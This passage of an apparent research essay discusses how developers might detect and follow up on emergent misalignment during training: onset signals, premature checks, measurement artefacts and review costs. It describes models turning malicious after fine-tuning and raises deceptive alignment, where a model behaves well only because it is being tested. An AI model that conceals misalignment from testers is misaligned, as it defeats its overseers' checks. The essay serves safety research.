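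Follow-up checks are most likely to miss dangers that also occurred in earlier runs. If every previous model learned to flatter users at about the same point and nobody noticed, developers using a list of transitions from those runs would treat this as normal. Researchers can overlook important changes. The map in *Embryology of a Language Model*, for example, revealed a structure that was an important part of the model's development but that researchers had not noticed before. A dangerous transition could also happen at the same time as a familiar one and be dismissed with it, so developers should compare the details of each change as well as its timing.

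Developers could search for transitions that resemble known dangers instead of clearing ones that look familiar. According to *Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behavior*, fine-tuning on different narrow tasks moves a model's weights in similar directions when it causes emergent misalignment. A new change in the same direction would deserve attention. But to use this as a test, developers would need to know how often harmless fine-tuning also moves the weights that way. The test also wouldn't help with a danger that has a different cause.

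### Does emergent misalignment have a recognisable onset?

Emergent misalignment is a useful test case because researchers can produce it on purpose and check for it throughout fine-tuning. Developers would know when to test for it if its onset were abrupt and a warning signal changed at a fixed time beforehand, but the evidence for this is mixed so far.

*Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026) describes experiments with rank-1 adapters in which models of several families and sizes learned the directions for misalignment within a narrow window of training steps. In *Decomposing Behavioral Phase Transitions in LLMs*, Arnold and Lörch developed ways to detect rapid changes in a model's answers, partly by having another language model rate the answers on qualities described in plain English. They found that the gradient norm peaked well before the behaviour changed.

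*Emergent Misalignment* (Park, Chauhan and Liu, 2026) tested a Qwen model with seven billion weights after every second training step. Another model scored its answers from 0 to 100 for "evil", meaning an intent to harm or manipulate. In models trained on two levels of misaligned medical data, the scores began to rise at steps 14 to 16, after 3–4% of training, and reached 31 and 47 by step 20. Scores for models trained on clean data stayed near zero.

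In these medical runs, the models also began to make up facts before they gave malicious answers. Park and colleagues call this a possible early warning and say it came 18 to 22 checkpoints ahead. They can't have measured that lead from when evil scores began to rise, because the rise began at steps 14 to 16, which are only the seventh and eighth checkpoints. The warning would also have misled developers in the maths runs, where scores for made-up facts passed 60 while evil scores stayed below 1.

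*An Emergent Mirage* contradicts the idea of a reliable internal signature. The gradient norm jumped when the researchers switched datasets, but otherwise had only one clear spike, which they considered spurious. The direction of the adapter's path fluctuated throughout training, whether the model was becoming more or less aligned. Differences in the model, the data or the way behaviour was measured might explain why Arnold and Lörch got a different result, so developers can't assume that an early sign in one setup will work in another.

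The onset may also look more abrupt than it is. *An Emergent Mirage* counted an answer as misaligned if it was coherent and its alignment score was below 30 out of 100. Suppose the average score falls steadily from 80 to 20, and individual answers vary around it with a standard deviation of 10. The share of answers below 30 rises from zero to only 2% in the first half of the decline, then to 84% by the end. Recording the average score as well as the share would show whether the change was sudden.

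Internal measurements can reveal a change before behavioural tests do, but this makes the measurements harder to interpret. In an exploratory experiment, one researcher fine-tuned two Llama models on medical advice, of which 5% to 100% was bad. At 5%, internal activity differed from that of a model trained on good advice by 28% as much as it did at 100%. The best behavioural tests gave a clear signal only at 50% or more. The tests may have missed a real problem, or the models may have learned something about the bad advice without becoming dangerous.

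### When a check comes too early

A behavioural test can miss a dangerous transition if developers run it as soon as the alarm goes off. If the gradient norm peaks well before the behaviour changes, as Arnold and Lörch found, a model tested at the peak may still answer every question well. Developers would then dismiss a true alarm. They could repeat the test at later checkpoints, or train a copy of the model further and test that.

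A follow-up check that finds no problem can also become outdated as training continues. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) restrained a set of internal features during fine-tuning to prevent emergent misalignment. This worked well for one pass through the data, but misalignment returned with further training, even with the restraint in place. A test after the first pass would have been accurate for that checkpoint, but its result would not have held for later ones.

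Superficial properties of the data can also affect the result. In *An Emergent Mirage*, a misaligned model seemed to recover after only 40 examples of good advice and to resist further attempts to misalign it. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. Once the researchers made the lengths similar, they could misalign the model again.

More capable models might behave well because they are being tested. Barez and colleagues warn that behavioural safety measures such as red-teaming, in which people try to provoke harmful responses, are not robust to *deceptive alignment*, in which a model appears aligned while pursuing other goals. Repeating such a test wouldn't help if the model behaved well each time because it was being tested. Internal tests are therefore most valuable for the dangers that behavioural tests are least likely to reveal, but developers also have the fewest confirmed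 examples of those dangers to use in calibrating internal tests.

### The review budget

The cost of follow-up is roughly the number of alarms multiplied by the cost of each check. Baker and colleagues spent about $2,000 to compute susceptibilities for all 384 attention heads at one checkpoint of a Pythia model with 410 million weights, and about $5,000 for a model with 1.4 billion. Developers need a checkpoint from each side of the transition to see what changed, so each alarm would cost about $10,000 to check on the larger model. At 101 alarms per run, the total would be about $1 million, and the leading models are far larger.

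Running a cheap test first can reduce the cost of follow-up. Suppose a behavioural test costs $200 and has the 90% sensitivity and 5% false-positive rate from the example. Running it on every alarm costs about $20,000 and leaves six alarms for the $10,000 check, for a total of about $79,000. If the test shares the monitor's errors and leaves 31 alarms, the total rises to about $329,000. In both cases, the cheap test dismisses one in ten true alarms, and the expensive check is never run on them.

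Developers can also make the expensive check cheaper. Baker and colleagues estimate that its computing time grows in proportion to

mC(T + kF),

where m is the number of components, C the number of samples (around 100), T the time for a training step, k the number of probe datasets and F the time for the model to process a batch without learning from it. If T is about 3F, checking 384 heads on 13 datasets takes 384 × 100 × (3 + 13) = 614,400 units of F. Using refined LLCs to locate the change takes about 115,200 units, because the sampling must cover every head. If only 20 heads look suspicious, testing the samples for those heads on the 13 datasets adds 26,000, for a total of about 141,000, or 23% of the original cost. But the saving comes from ignoring the other 364 heads, so it depends on locating the change correctly.

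Developers must also decide whether to pause training during a check. In the earlier hypothetical run, each idle day cost $480,000, so pausing for a three-day check would cost $1.44 million per alarm. If training continues, the team loses those three days only when the alarm is true and training has to restart from an earlier checkpoint. At a precision of 1%, the average loss is about $14,000 per alarm. On computing costs alone, continuing is cheaper, provided the team has saved a checkpoint from before the transition. A pause makes sense if the model could do harm during the check, for example because it can run programs on the company's computers.

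Delays also make it harder to find the cause. If 10,000 transitions are spread evenly over a 100-day run, about 300 more occur during a three-day check. A team that tests the current model instead of the saved checkpoints would have to work out which transition caused any difference it found. The longer a check takes, the more training builds on the transition. If the team confirms the danger after three weeks, returning to the earlier checkpoint discards about $10 million of training.
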